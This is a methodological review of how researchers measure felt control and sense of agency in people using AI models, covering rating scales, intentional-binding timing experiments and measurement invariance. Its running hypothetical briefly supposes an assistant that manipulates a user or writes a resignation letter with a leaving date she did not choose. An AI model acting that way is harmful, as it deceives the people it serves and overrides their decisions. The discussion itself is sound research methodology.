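Psychologists developed the Sense of Agency Rating Scale for research on hypnosis. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues*, a study of virtual reality, used a general version with ten items. Some items concern involuntariness, the feeling that one's actions were not one's own, and could work for a conversation with an assistant. The others concern effortlessness, which on this scale is a sign that agency has changed. But people use assistants to save effort, so high effortlessness might only mean that the product worked.

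### Inferring control from success

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, separated control from performance by reducing participants' control while helping them perform better. Seventeen students used the left and right arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded to each key press after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, the computer secretly helped by ignoring any key press that would have turned the dot away from the square when it was already heading roughly towards it. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they felt the dot was under their control.

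| Delay | Key presses ignored in assisted trials | Effect of assistance on speed | Effect of assistance on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | None detected | None detected |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster | Higher |

At the two longer delays, participants felt *more* in control when the computer was discarding nearly half of their key presses. Only one of the 17 noticed that the dot often failed to respond when it was heading for the square. At the shortest delay, the computer discarded almost a third of the key presses without making participants any faster, and their ratings were practically the same as without assistance. This is just as troubling for anyone who wants to use such ratings, because they did not reflect the discarded key presses even when there was no improvement in performance to mask them.

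However, the ratings depended on more than performance. Participants felt less in control with assistance at 400 milliseconds than without it at 100 milliseconds, even though they did at least as well. Wen and colleagues conclude that when the match between what people do and what they see is clear, they rely on it to judge their control, and when it is unclear, they rely on their success. With advice, the match is unclear, because nobody can perceive directly how far an assistant's remark on Tuesday led to a decision on Friday.

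The participants do seem to have had more control over reaching the square, since they wanted to reach it and the computer ignored only their mistakes. Similarly, a driver whose car corrects a skid can reasonably say that she controls where it goes. But a participant who changed her mind halfway and wanted to steer somewhere else could not have turned the dot away, so she had less control over choosing another goal. Participants in the advice trial have no fixed goal like the square, because they are still deciding what they want. An assistant would have to decide what counted as a mistake before it could filter out their mistakes.

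Assistance also made the steering smoother, which could have affected the ratings directly. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, avoided this problem by making success depend on luck. Their participants steered a dot to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue, and succeeded only if the target was white when the dot arrived. Successful and failed trials were almost identical until the end, but participants reported more control after the successes. Knowing about outside help may not prevent the error. Wen and colleagues cite a computer game study by Janet Metcalfe and Matthew Greene, in which players' ratings of control followed their scores even when they knew that outside factors had largely produced the improvement.

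This can reverse the result of a trial. Suppose that ratings depend equally on actual control and on how well things went:

felt control = 0.5 × actual control + 0.5 × success + error

If an assistant lowers actual control by 0.4 standard deviations and raises success by 0.6, felt control rises by 0.1. The researcher would correctly report that the assistant made people feel more in control, but readers would probably take this to mean that people had more actual control.

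Adjusting for participants' ratings of how well things went, which she might try as a fix, would bias the comparison between the groups. The assistant affects success, and other things, such as a cheerful temperament or an easy decision, can raise ratings of both success and control. Asking about control straight after the decision, before anyone knows whether the new job is a good one, and again once they do, is safer. If ratings rise among people whose jobs turned out well and fall among the rest, the outcome is probably affecting how they remember the decision. Asking early removes only part of the problem, because the first rating can still reflect how good the advice seemed.

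### Controls that do not work

Felt control might also come from simply having something to adjust. The best-known test is *The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people browsed a Twitter feed with a slider that supposedly changed how popular the posts were. They were more satisfied with the feed when they had the slider, even if it did not work. But the non-working slider still changed the feed by putting the posts in random order, and people may have liked the variety. The main result also concerned satisfaction, and someone can be satisfied with a feed without feeling that she controls it.

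In a follow-up co-authored by Vaccaro, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) gave 762 American adults a feed with no slider, a working slider or a fake one, and separately varied whether posts appeared in chronological or random order. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a further study with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, which suggests that they expected it to improve the feed and judged the result accordingly. The evidence did not support the idea that random order was more enjoyable, or that people value having a control they never use.

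Earlier research on games of chance suggested that people feel more likely to win if they choose their own ticket. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested this in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, reported in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. This is evidence against the idea that any choice, even one that doesn't affect the outcome, makes people feel powerful, although expecting to win is different from feeling in control of a conversation.

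A company therefore can't be sure that adding a setting that does nothing will raise felt control, and a researcher can't assume that high ratings come from such a setting. To test a particular product, the researcher could disconnect a setting, such as one labelled "give my priorities more weight", for a random half of users. If both halves report equal control, the rating does not detect whether the setting works. This test deceives participants, so they would need an explanation afterwards.

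### Felt control in studies of AI

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people are rating their control or the outcome. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, participants felt more in control when the agent writing their messages consulted them only about risky ones. The study also varied how much the agent knew about them. Among users who approved every message, some had an agent with access to all the personal information they had provided, including things they did not want the other people in the discussion to know. Others had an agent with no personal information. Both groups had the same power to edit or block messages, but users whose agent had no personal information rated their control 0.67 points higher. They may have felt in control because nothing could go badly wrong, or the other users may have been right to feel that the agent's access to their secrets was itself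 a loss of control. The rating can't distinguish these explanations.

In other studies, people rate the results they get from AI highly but their own control lower. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students and mostly daily users. Their satisfaction averaged 4.22 out of 5 and their perceived control 3.33, and the two ratings correlated at 0.32. Pyae concludes that a chatbot can serve people well without making them feel in control.

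The correlation supports this better than the averages do. Some statements are easier to agree with than others, so averages of 4.22 for satisfaction and 3.33 for control do not show that people have more satisfaction than control, just as a higher mark in French than in physics may only mean that the French exam was easier. Pyae measured control with a single item, which is likely to be noisy, and noise weakens correlations. If the item's reliability were 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.48, given the reliability of 0.90 for satisfaction. But people rated both in one sitting on the same kind of scale, which tends to strengthen correlations. Satisfaction and control are probably related but distinct, though the survey can't show how closely they are related.

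People do seem to respond to who is in charge when there is no outcome to judge. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people imagined using four household robots and rated each on six items modelled on the Sense of Agency Scale. On a five-point scale, ratings were about 0.9 points lower for an autonomous robot they had taught than for one they steered themselves, and about 2 points lower for one steered by a stranger. This is encouraging because it suggests that people dislike handing control to someone else more than they dislike automation. But participants had already been told that they would have "full control" over the motions of the robot they steered, so their agreement that they would be in control of it mainly reflects that description.

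### Rewording the items for AI

Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, studied 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. In four groups of 60, a language model built each person an app for their goal. Two of these groups could ask for up to three revisions, and in two the model also received what participants had written about their interests. The fifth group got a standard tracker without AI. Everyone then rated seven items adapted from the Sense of Agency Scale, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score with a reliability of 0.71.

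| Original item | Reworded item | Who might score low without lacking control |
|---|---|---|
| "I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else" | "I was just an instrument in the hands of the AI system" | Someone who thinks the researchers, not the AI, were using her |
| "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me" | "The outcomes of my actions generally surprised me" | Someone delighted by a design she had not thought of |
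| "I am completely responsible for everything that results from my actions" | "I am completely responsible for the resulting app" | Someone who knows that a model wrote the code |

The last row shows the most serious problem. On the general scale, denying responsibility for the results of one's own actions may well indicate a weak sense of agency, but a person who denies complete responsibility for software that an AI wrote is just being accurate. The group with the standard tracker also had to say whether they were an instrument of an AI system that had built nothing for them. Participants in the search group of the advice trial would face the same problem.

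The evidence for the original scale does not apply to this selection of items. Five of the seven items come from the negative half and two from the positive half, and the seven include both items that Tapal and colleagues dropped. Using a single score assumes that the items measure one attribute, but the original researchers found two. A reliability of 0.71 doesn't show whether a single score is justified, because items that measure two moderately related attributes can also produce that value.

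Being able to revise the app had no detectable effect on the sense of agency or any other outcome. This could mean that the items are insensitive, but revising may also have given people little actual control. For each request, the model rewrote the whole app from the original plan, without access to the current version or earlier requests, so a participant who asked for a bigger button could lose a colour she had asked for before. With groups of 60, the study could also detect only fairly large effects. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to record whether requested changes appeared and lasted.

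A more direct approach is to ask people how a tool affected their agency. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, had eight colleagues at Google DeepMind try a tool that makes images, stories and videos and shows users its assumptions before generating anything. Participants then chose between five statements: the tool "augmented", "increased", "preserved", "reduced" or "diminished" their sense of agency. The average rating was 4.38 out of 5. Wang and Pushkarna present the study as exploratory and do not claim to have shown an effect, but others may well copy the question, which rests on several assumptions.

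Asking people to rate their sense of agency assumes that they know what the term means and mean the same thing by it. Wang and Pushkarna gave participants a definition, but also asked them for their own. One described getting an AI to follow instructions reliably, another being able to take some credit for the result, and a third having informed choices. Under the first definition, a rating of agency is close to a rating of product quality. Across the eight participants, agency ratings correlated with control ratings at 0.95, which suggests that participants barely distinguished the two. The order of the answer options is also unclear, since few people could say why "augmented" ranks above "increased".

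The question also requires participants to estimate the tool's causal effect themselves. To say that a tool increased her agency, a participant must remember how much she had before, estimate how much she has now, and attribute the difference to the tool rather than to the task, her mood or half an hour of practice. People can't reliably make such attributions, which is why experiments use control groups. Finally, participants knew that the study was about the tool's effect on their agency, and they were rating their own employer's product, so they could easily guess which answer would be welcome.

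For the advice trial, a better item would name neither the tool nor any change. Both groups could rate the statement "I decided what to do about my job", and the researcher could calculate the difference between their ratings herself.

### Does felt control matter in itself?

A defender of these ratings could answer much of this criticism by saying that feeling in control is valuable whether or not the feeling is accurate. A patient who feels that everyone else is running her life is suffering, even if she signs every form herself. Yang and colleagues cite research linking a greater sense of control to better physical and mental health in older adults. *Validation of the Italian Sense of Agency Scale* cites findings that the sense of agency is positively linked to health and negatively linked to depression, and *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* connects it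 with feelings of responsibility.

This is a good reason to measure felt control, but most of the evidence concerns people's general beliefs about their lives, not ratings given after one conversation. Even for general beliefs, the link may depend on related attitudes. When Tapal and colleagues accounted for people's confidence in their abilities and their belief that they control what happens to them, neither half of the scale correlated with depressive symptoms. A company that wants to claim its assistant improves users' wellbeing by giving them a sense of control should measure wellbeing as well.

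Someone who feels that a decision was hers may be readier to stand by it, or to correct it when it goes wrong. But if an assistant steered her towards a bad decision, the same feeling may lead her to blame herself and not the company behind it. A high rating of felt control can indicate that she is likely to accept responsibility, but whether she should depends on what she knew and what she could have done differently.

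With random assignment and identical questions, a difference in ratings can support the claim that people who used the assistant felt more in control of their decision than people who searched the web, provided that the question works the same way in both groups. It can't support the claim that the assistant gave them more control, which would require knowing whether their choices took effect. The nurse would probably rate her control over resigning highly, although the letter she sent unread contained a leaving date she had not chosen. To detect the error, the researcher would have to compare the date in the letter with the one she had asked for.

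## Time judgements as a measure of agency

Ratings of felt control depend partly on how well things turned out, and participants can adjust their ratings to match what they guess the researcher hopes to find. Some experimenters therefore ask about time. A participant presses a key, a tone sounds a moment later, and she reports when the two events happened or how long the gap between them seemed. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they caused the tone by a voluntary press. This effect is called intentional binding, and many psychologists take its size as a measure of the feeling of agency, as distinct from the explicit judgement of agency.

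### Two ways to measure binding

Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported the effect in 2002. Moore and Obhi (2012), in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*, a review of the first decade of research, describe the procedure. It uses a clock that Benjamin Libet had introduced for experiments on the will. A hand goes round a small dial every 2.56 seconds, and participants report where it was when something happened. They do this in four blocks of trials:

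1. They press a key whenever they like, hear no tone, and report the time of the press.
2. They press nothing, hear a tone, and report the time of the tone.
3. They press the key, hear a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later, and report the time of the press.
4. They do the same again but report the time of the tone.

Blocks 1 and 2 show how a person misjudges each event on its own. The researcher then calculates how far the judgements shift when the press causes the tone:

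action binding = lateness of the judged press with a tone − lateness of the judged press alone

outcome binding = lateness of the judged tone alone − lateness of the judged tone after a press

total binding = action binding + outcome binding

Suppose a participant's estimate of when she made a press is 5 ms too early when the press occurs alone and 10 ms too late when it causes a tone. Her action binding is 15 ms. If her estimate of when a tone occurred is 10 ms too late when the tone occurs alone and 25 ms too early when her press causes it, her outcome binding is 35 ms and her total binding is 50 ms.

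Haggard and colleagues also used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make participants' hands twitch before the tone. The judged times of the twitch and the tone moved apart instead of together. *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency* (Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues, 2020) describes a further condition in which participants only heard the click of a sham pulse before the tone, and neither judgement shifted. So neither two events in close succession nor a movement of the hand was enough to produce binding. This was the main reason researchers connected binding with agency.

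Interval estimation is quicker than the clock method. Participants press a key, hear a tone after a delay that varies from trial to trial, and estimate the delay in milliseconds. In a variant, they hold down a key for as long as the delay seemed to last. They give only one answer per trial and can keep their eyes on a task, but the answer doesn't show whether the perceived time of the press or of the tone shifted.

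Suppose a participant judges a 500 ms gap before a tone to be 440 ms when the gap starts with her own key press, and 510 ms when it starts with a passive event, such as a light that comes on by itself. Her binding is 510 − 440 = 70 ms. Without the passive event, the researcher might compare 440 with the true 500 and report 60 ms. That figure mixes binding with her general idea of how long half a second is, and few people have practised judging milliseconds. Another participant might answer 330 ms for the key press and 400 ms for the passive event. His binding is also 70 ms, but comparing 330 with the true 500 would give 170 ms.

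Such errors can be large. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, had people in virtual reality watch a button go down by itself and then estimate the time until a tone. The true gaps averaged 467 ms, but in one experiment the estimates averaged 308 ms. A researcher who relied on raw errors would find 159 ms of "binding" in people who had not acted. The passive event used for comparison has to match the active one in everything except agency, and much of the dispute over binding is about whether any passive event does.

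### When a computer helps

In 2012, Coyle, Moore and colleagues brought both procedures to research on computer use in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. In one of their experiments, 24 people used a mouse to hit whichever of two targets they liked, while the program assisted them by pulling the cursor towards the nearer one. At the highest level of assistance, the cursor moved to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. Each hit caused a beep after 150, 400 or 700 ms, and participants estimated the delay 36 times at each level.

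| Assistance | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

Estimates hardly changed with mild assistance, rose by about 26 ms from mild to medium, and did not rise further at the highest level. Coyle and colleagues concluded that a computer can help people up to a certain point without weakening their sense of agency, but that more help weakens it. If so, designers could look for the most assistance that leaves users' sense of agency intact.

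The evidence for such a threshold is thin. The difference between mild and medium assistance was statistically clear, but the overall difference among the four levels was borderline (p = 0.05). The experiment had no passive baseline, so the change of sign between mild and medium has no special meaning. Coyle and colleagues recommend using interval estimation to compare conditions, not to measure the amount of binding in any one of them. Stronger assistance also changed how participants' hands moved and how fast the cursor arrived, and either could affect their perception of time. In *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (2013), Coyle called the possible tipping point intriguing and asked for further replication.

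The result also contrasts with the dot-steering experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people rated their control higher when the computer secretly helped them. The ratings may have depended on success, and binding on the person's own contribution. Testing this would require an experiment with both measures, because the two tasks were different and Coyle and colleagues did not collect ratings of control.

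### Instructing a computer

Asking an assistant to do something differs from moving a mouse with some help because the computer carries out the action. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on such requests.

In one experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, a key press caused a beep, a synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In half of the trials participants gave a specific instruction with an arrow key, and in the other half they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The design was based on an earlier experiment in which a person, rather than a computer, followed the instructions. On each trial participants estimated the length of one of three gaps: from press to beep, from beep to voice, or from voice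 to movement. Compared with the actual gaps, they underestimated the first, showed no clear error for the second, and overestimated the third. Giving a specific instruction made no detectable difference.

The other experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, removed the beep and made the task a game. The voice answered the key press directly, and a ghost then moved left or right, which won or lost the participant ten points. Participants who could choose the direction chose the winning one in 99% of trials. After every 18 trials they also rated, from 0 to 4, the extent to which they had caused the ghost to move.

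| Gap | Average error after adjusting for length | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to computer's voice | −41.9 ms | p = 0.006 |
| Computer's voice to ghost's movement | +30.6 ms | p = 0.059 |

Again, specific instructions did not change the time estimates but changed the ratings a great deal. Most people who had chosen the direction said they had caused the movement, and most who had pressed the space bar said they had not. Didion and colleagues conclude that people have a feeling of agency over the computer's immediate response but not over the final outcome, even when they judge that they caused it. They recommend that designers who want users to take responsibility prompt them to reflect instead of relying on instinct.

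The ratings are the more informative result. Pressing the space bar also made the ghost move, so participants could truthfully have said that they caused the movement. They seem instead to have rated whether they had decided where it went. After general instructions, they gave low ratings whether they won or lost points, so good luck did not make them feel in control, unlike in the experiment by Oishi and colleagues.

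The claim that binding was absent for the final outcome is much weaker because of how the researchers prepared the data. Errors depend strongly on the length of the gap, so Didion and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the error from the length and analysed the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted errors). Residuals from an ordinary regression average zero over the data used to fit it, so if they are negative on average for one kind of gap, they must be positive on average for the other.

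Suppose that people underestimated the gap after their key press by 100 ms and the gap before the ghost's movement by 30 ms, and that the two gaps were equally long and equally common. The average error is −65 ms, and subtracting it leaves residuals of −35 and +35 ms. A test against zero would indicate binding for the computer's response and none for the outcome, even though people underestimated both gaps. For the outcome, the test can only show that binding was below the experiment's average. The published figures, −41.9 and +30.6 ms, are roughly equal and opposite, as this arithmetic would produce, and removing some trials after the regression could explain why they don't match exactly.

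The researchers mention that raw errors gave similar results in the experiment with the square. But without a passive baseline, even a raw error of zero would not show that binding was absent. The remaining evidence is a difference of just over 70 ms between the two gaps. That might reflect a loss of agency, but one gap ran from a key press to a voice and the other from a voice to a movement on the screen. A spoken word also lasts long enough for people to disagree about when the gap began. Trials in which the computer speaks and the ghost moves without anybody pressing a key would show how people judge the second gap when they have no part in it.

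### Does binding need an intention?

All of these conclusions assume that binding reflects agency. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). People in virtual reality pressed a button, watched a virtual hand replay a press, or saw the button move by itself. The gap between the button's movement and the tone that followed seemed equally short when they pressed and when they watched the hand, and longer when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up experiment, participants reported more agency over their own presses than over the virtual hand's, so a false feeling of having acted did not seem to explain the result.

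Suzuki and colleagues proposed causal binding instead. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by one of the team, explains that people perceive events as closer together in space and time when they infer that the events have a common cause. A key press and its tone would be only one example. If this is right, binding in a study of AI may show only that users believe the program responds to them.

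Wiesing and Zimmermann could not reproduce the result in three experiments with 26 people each. In the first, they grouped gaps of the same length because they suspected that people's estimates in the original study had drifted towards the average gap, hiding a difference. In the second, they returned to a random order. In the third, they replayed each participant's own recorded movements, as Suzuki and colleagues had done.

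| Experiment | Own press | Watched a hand press | Button moved by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps of equal length together | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Random order | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Random order, participant's own movements replayed | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

People gave the shortest estimates after their own presses every time, and watching a hand never made the gap seem clearly shorter than watching a button move alone. Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention drives binding. They did not find out why the original study got a different result. Grouping the gaps had not clearly reduced the drift towards the average, but they still tentatively suspect that the older study tracked hand movements less precisely.

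Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments also leave open whether intention caused the effect, because people who pressed the button moved their hands and people who watched did not. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, separated movement from intention by comparing a voluntary movement, a passive movement and an outside event that were about equally predictable. Time estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, and both were shorter than after the outside event. Moving, or feeling oneself move, may therefore account for the effect that Wiesing and Zimmermann attributed to intention.

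Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), a group in Würzburg, reached a similar conclusion in *Intentional Binding* by having people press a key in every condition. They first made the usual comparison. When 40 participants turned a white symbol yellow by pressing a key, they underestimated the delay by 149 ms. When a symbol appeared and changed colour without them, they underestimated it by 79 ms. The 70 ms difference is the binding effect. Participants also rated their responsibility higher when they pressed the key (74%) than when they did not (11%).

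In the next experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the press again turned a white symbol yellow. In the other, the symbols had already been changing colour at random, so the change after the press looked like another random one. Participants felt responsible only for the yellow symbol, yet they underestimated the delay by 131 ms in that condition and by 143 ms in the other. This difference was well within chance and in the opposite direction to a binding effect. A Bayesian analysis favoured no binding effect over an effect of the usual size by about seven to one. Gutzeit and colleagues suspect that the usual passive baseline differs from the active condition in movement, attention and mental effort, and that these differences produce the effect researchers have attributed to agency.

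### The case for keeping the measure

A defender of binding as a measure of agency could reply that the Würzburg ratings concern the judgement of agency, whereas binding is supposed to reflect the feeling. A colour change did follow every press, and people might have registered that regularity without believing they were responsible. This is possible, but if binding can stay the same whether or not people believe they were responsible, ratings can no longer confirm that it measures agency, and its defenders need other evidence.

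Time judgements have some validity as a measure of agency. Moore and Obhi describe experiments in which a key press caused a tone in 80% of trials in some blocks and 20% in others. Participants judged their presses as later when a tone was likely, even on trials where no tone came. The movement was the same in both kinds of block, so only the expectation could have made the difference. When an outside force moved the finger, there was no such difference. A baseline without movement can't explain this result.

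The involuntary twitches in Haggard's original experiment are weaker support than they seem. Gutzeit and colleagues point out that people could not predict when the magnetic pulse would come, and predictability affects time perception. They cite a later experiment that made voluntary and involuntary movements equally predictable and found no difference in binding.

Another reply is that people who show binding while watching may feel some agency. Cai (2024) reports more binding in people who watched an avatar's hand act after they had experienced controlling it, and interprets this as an illusion of agency. The explanation may be correct for that experiment, but it fits badly with the ratings Suzuki and colleagues collected. It also makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can attribute any binding without action to a hidden illusion of agency.

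Hoerl and colleagues suggest that the evidence could be reconciled if binding reflects a belief that one event caused another, and acting strengthens that belief. Someone who chooses when to press a switch and sees the light come on has better grounds for thinking that the switch works than someone who watches it move at a moment that something else may have determined. Binding would then measure causal belief, which agency increases. Hoerl and colleagues also describe a rival account in which causal belief and voluntary action affect binding through separate mechanisms whose effects add up. On either account, a researcher who finds more binding with one interface than with another has to rule out that one responds more obviously than the other before attributing the difference in binding to agency.

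A separate difficulty is that individuals often don't show the average pattern. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, reports that the usual pattern appeared in the averages of two datasets, but that 15 of 35 people in one and 11 of 20 in the other had either action binding or outcome binding reversed. This is unsurprising given how widely scores vary. In an experiment by Coyle and colleagues with an ordinary keypad, action binding averaged 6.8 ms with a standard deviation of 45.6, and outcome binding averaged 36.1 ms with a standard deviation of 45.5. If the two are independent and normally distributed, about 56% of people will have at least one of them reversed. The average effect can still be real, but a person's binding score is not a sound basis for deciding whether that person feels in control.

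### Binding and ratings compared

*Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) tested 78 people in Budapest to see whether those who show more binding also give higher ratings of agency. Participants reproduced gaps of 200, 400 and 1,200 ms between a key press and a tone, or between two tones that the computer played. They also rated how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones. In a separate task, they compared the loudness of tones. People often hear a sound they have caused as slightly quieter, and researchers use this effect, called sensory attenuation, as another indirect measure of agency.

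Binding correlated with the confidence ratings at only 0.08 to 0.17, depending on the delay, and with sensory attenuation at 0.13 to 0.25. None of these correlations was statistically significant. Binding at one delay correlated with binding at the others at 0.41 to 0.72, so noise in the binding scores is not enough to explain the weak correlations.

The study does not rule out a modest relationship. With 78 people, a correlation of 0.13 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.34, and the ratings came from a single question asked only after each block. A bigger problem is that everyone really had caused the tones, which Dewey and Knoblich acknowledge may have been too obvious for the ratings to reflect any subtler feeling. If participants' sense of agency barely varied, the differences in both measures would be mostly error, and the two could be uncorrelated even if both measured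 agency. The Würzburg experiment is stronger evidence against binding as a measure of agency, because it changed people's sense of responsibility and found that binding did not change with it.

Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 finding that people's scores on the two measures of binding, the clock and interval estimation, are uncorrelated. Evidence that supports one measure may therefore not support the other.

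In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) asked whether binding is related to users' experience of a device. Coyle and colleagues had found more binding when people tapped their own forearm than when they pressed a keypad. Bergström and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 people, added a touchpad, and found total binding of 96 ms for skin, 54 ms for the button and 41 ms for the touchpad. They then had 42 people play a simple shooting game with each device and rate their control on three questions.

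Players rated their control higher with skin than with the touchpad on all three questions, as the binding results would predict. But they rated the button higher than skin on one question and about the same on the other two. They had also hit more targets with the button (96%) than with skin or the touchpad (both 92%). Bergström and colleagues suggest that binding and felt control are linked but that success can hide the link. This would fit the other evidence that people infer control from success.

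However, the players did not do the binding task, so the comparison is between three devices, not people, and one of the two comparisons failed. Tapping one's arm also produces a sensation in both the finger and the arm. That could make the events seem closer together in time and the device feel more like part of one's body, even if binding does not measure agency.

### What carries over to a chat assistant

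A participant in the advice trial presses Enter, waits two or three seconds for the first word, and then watches the rest of the reply appear over another ten. The clock procedure is poorly suited to delays this long, since binding in the original study weakened at delays of 450 and 600 ms, as Dewey and Knoblich note. Studies that ask people to estimate the delay directly have found binding at up to 4 seconds, so interval estimation might just cover the wait for the first word. Even then, the researcher would have to decide whether the outcome is the first word, the last word, or the moment when the participant understands the advice.

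The greater problem is that binding between pressing Enter and the reply would reflect only the participant's sense that she made the assistant answer. A manipulative assistant answers just as promptly as an honest one, so binding may not distinguish them. Her decision to leave her job may take shape over three weeks, so it has no equivalent of the tone, and she can't repeat it 36 times to produce a stable average. Bergström and colleagues say that binding tasks regularly need over 20 minutes of close attention per condition, which would interrupt the conversation.

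Comparing the assistant with a search engine adds another confound, because a page of links usually appears faster than a written reply. The researcher could slow the search engine down to match, but she would then be testing a product that nobody uses.

The method is better suited to small questions about an interface in which a single action has an immediate effect. Suppose a company wants to know whether users feel less agency when they accept a suggested sentence than when they choose one of two. Participants could press the same key in both conditions and see a sentence of the same length appear after the same delays. In further trials, the text would appear without a key press. If binding and ratings of control both differed between the conditions in the same direction, the company would have some evidence about the feeling of producing the sentence, but none about whether the sentence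 expressed what the user thinks.

For the advice trial, the contrast between specific and general instructions is more useful than the timing task. A researcher could randomly assign participants to ask the assistant for "a resignation letter" or for one with a particular leaving date and reason, and then ask how much they had determined what the letter said. In the experiments by Didion and colleagues, the computer always carried out specific instructions, so people who claimed to have caused the outcome were right. The nurse had chosen a specific date, but her assistant wrote down a later one. If the researcher made the assistant depart from some instructions in the same way, she could find out whether people base their judgements on what they asked for or on what the letter says.

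## Whether scores can be compared across groups and over time

Timing tasks can't measure a decision that takes three weeks to form, so the advice trial will depend largely on questionnaires. Suppose that after a month the assistant group averages 0.2 points higher than the search group on four items about autonomy. The assistant may have made people more autonomous, or it may only have changed how they answer. A researcher who reports a gain is assuming measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the attribute give the same answers on average, regardless of their group or when they are asked.

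### How researchers test for invariance

The test uses the model from the first section, in which an answer is the item's baseline (usually called the intercept), plus its loading times the attribute, plus error. The researcher fits this model to both groups at once, then forces more and more of its parameters to be equal across them. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes four levels of invariance.

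| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What the researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which attribute | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the attribute relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Group averages |
| Strict | The amount of error in each item as well | Group averages, as before |

Suppose the item "I had a real choice" has a loading of 1 among people who searched the web and 0.5 among people who used the assistant. A one-point difference in autonomy then changes the answer by a full point in the first group and half a point in the second, so metric invariance fails. If the loadings are equal but assistant users give higher answers than web searchers at the same level of autonomy, scalar invariance fails. *Measurement Equivalence/Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) explains that under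 scalar invariance, all the items show the same difference between the groups after adjustment for their loadings.

The advice trial needs scalar invariance because it compares averages. Comparing individuals from different groups also requires the groups to have the same average level of the attribute and the scale to be equally reliable in both. Sočan shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that without these conditions, two people with the same total score can have different expected levels of the attribute. A company that wanted to identify individual users with low autonomy would need these conditions to hold too.

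Each restriction makes the model fit the data a little worse, and the researcher has to decide how much worse is acceptable. A chi-square test checks whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce, but in a large sample it can reject a model over a trivial difference. Most researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1. By convention, they accept a restriction if it lowers the CFI by no more than about 0.01. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that violated invariance and found that a cutoff of 0.002 worked well. Khademi, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Appropriacy of CFI and TLI Cutoff Value in Multiple-Group CFA Test*, caution that 0.01 may not suit some tests, such as those with yes-or-no items.

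If one or two items cause the failure, researchers often let those items differ between the groups and keep the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues report that methodologists have proposed that at least two items should have equal loadings and intercepts. A few studies found this insufficient, but a later simulation found that it worked under various conditions.

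The number of items also limits what a researcher can test. A single item, such as "I decided what to do about my job", allows no test. With three items, a one-attribute model has as many unknowns as the data have variances and covariances, so it fits almost any data perfectly and the configural step provides no test. The autonomy part of the BPN-TU, the needs scale for technology, has this problem because it has three items. A researcher who writes new items about a decision should therefore write at least four. The number of participants she needs depends on how large a violation she wants to detect.

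### A false gain in autonomy

Suppose the trial uses four items with equal loadings. Two concern choice ("I had a real choice" and "I had several options"), and the other two are "I did what I really wanted" and "I felt free to say no". Suppose also that the two groups do not differ in autonomy and had the same number of options. The assistant presented the options in a numbered list, but the search group found them scattered across a dozen web pages and did not think of them as options when they answered, so the assistant group's answers to the two choice items are 0.4 points higher on average.

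The average of the four items rises by 0.2 points. If its standard deviation is 0.8, that is a standardised effect of 0.25, which many researchers would consider worth publishing. A researcher needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this false gain. If the scale's reliability is 0.80, a chi-square test of invariance needs only about 70 in each group for the same chance of detecting that the gain differs between items. A trial large enough to detect the false gain should therefore also be large enough to reveal the problem, provided that somebody runs the invariance test.

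The test works less well if the assistant raises scores on more of the items. This table shows what happens in a large trial when scores on one, two, three or all four items rise by 0.4 points but autonomy stays the same.

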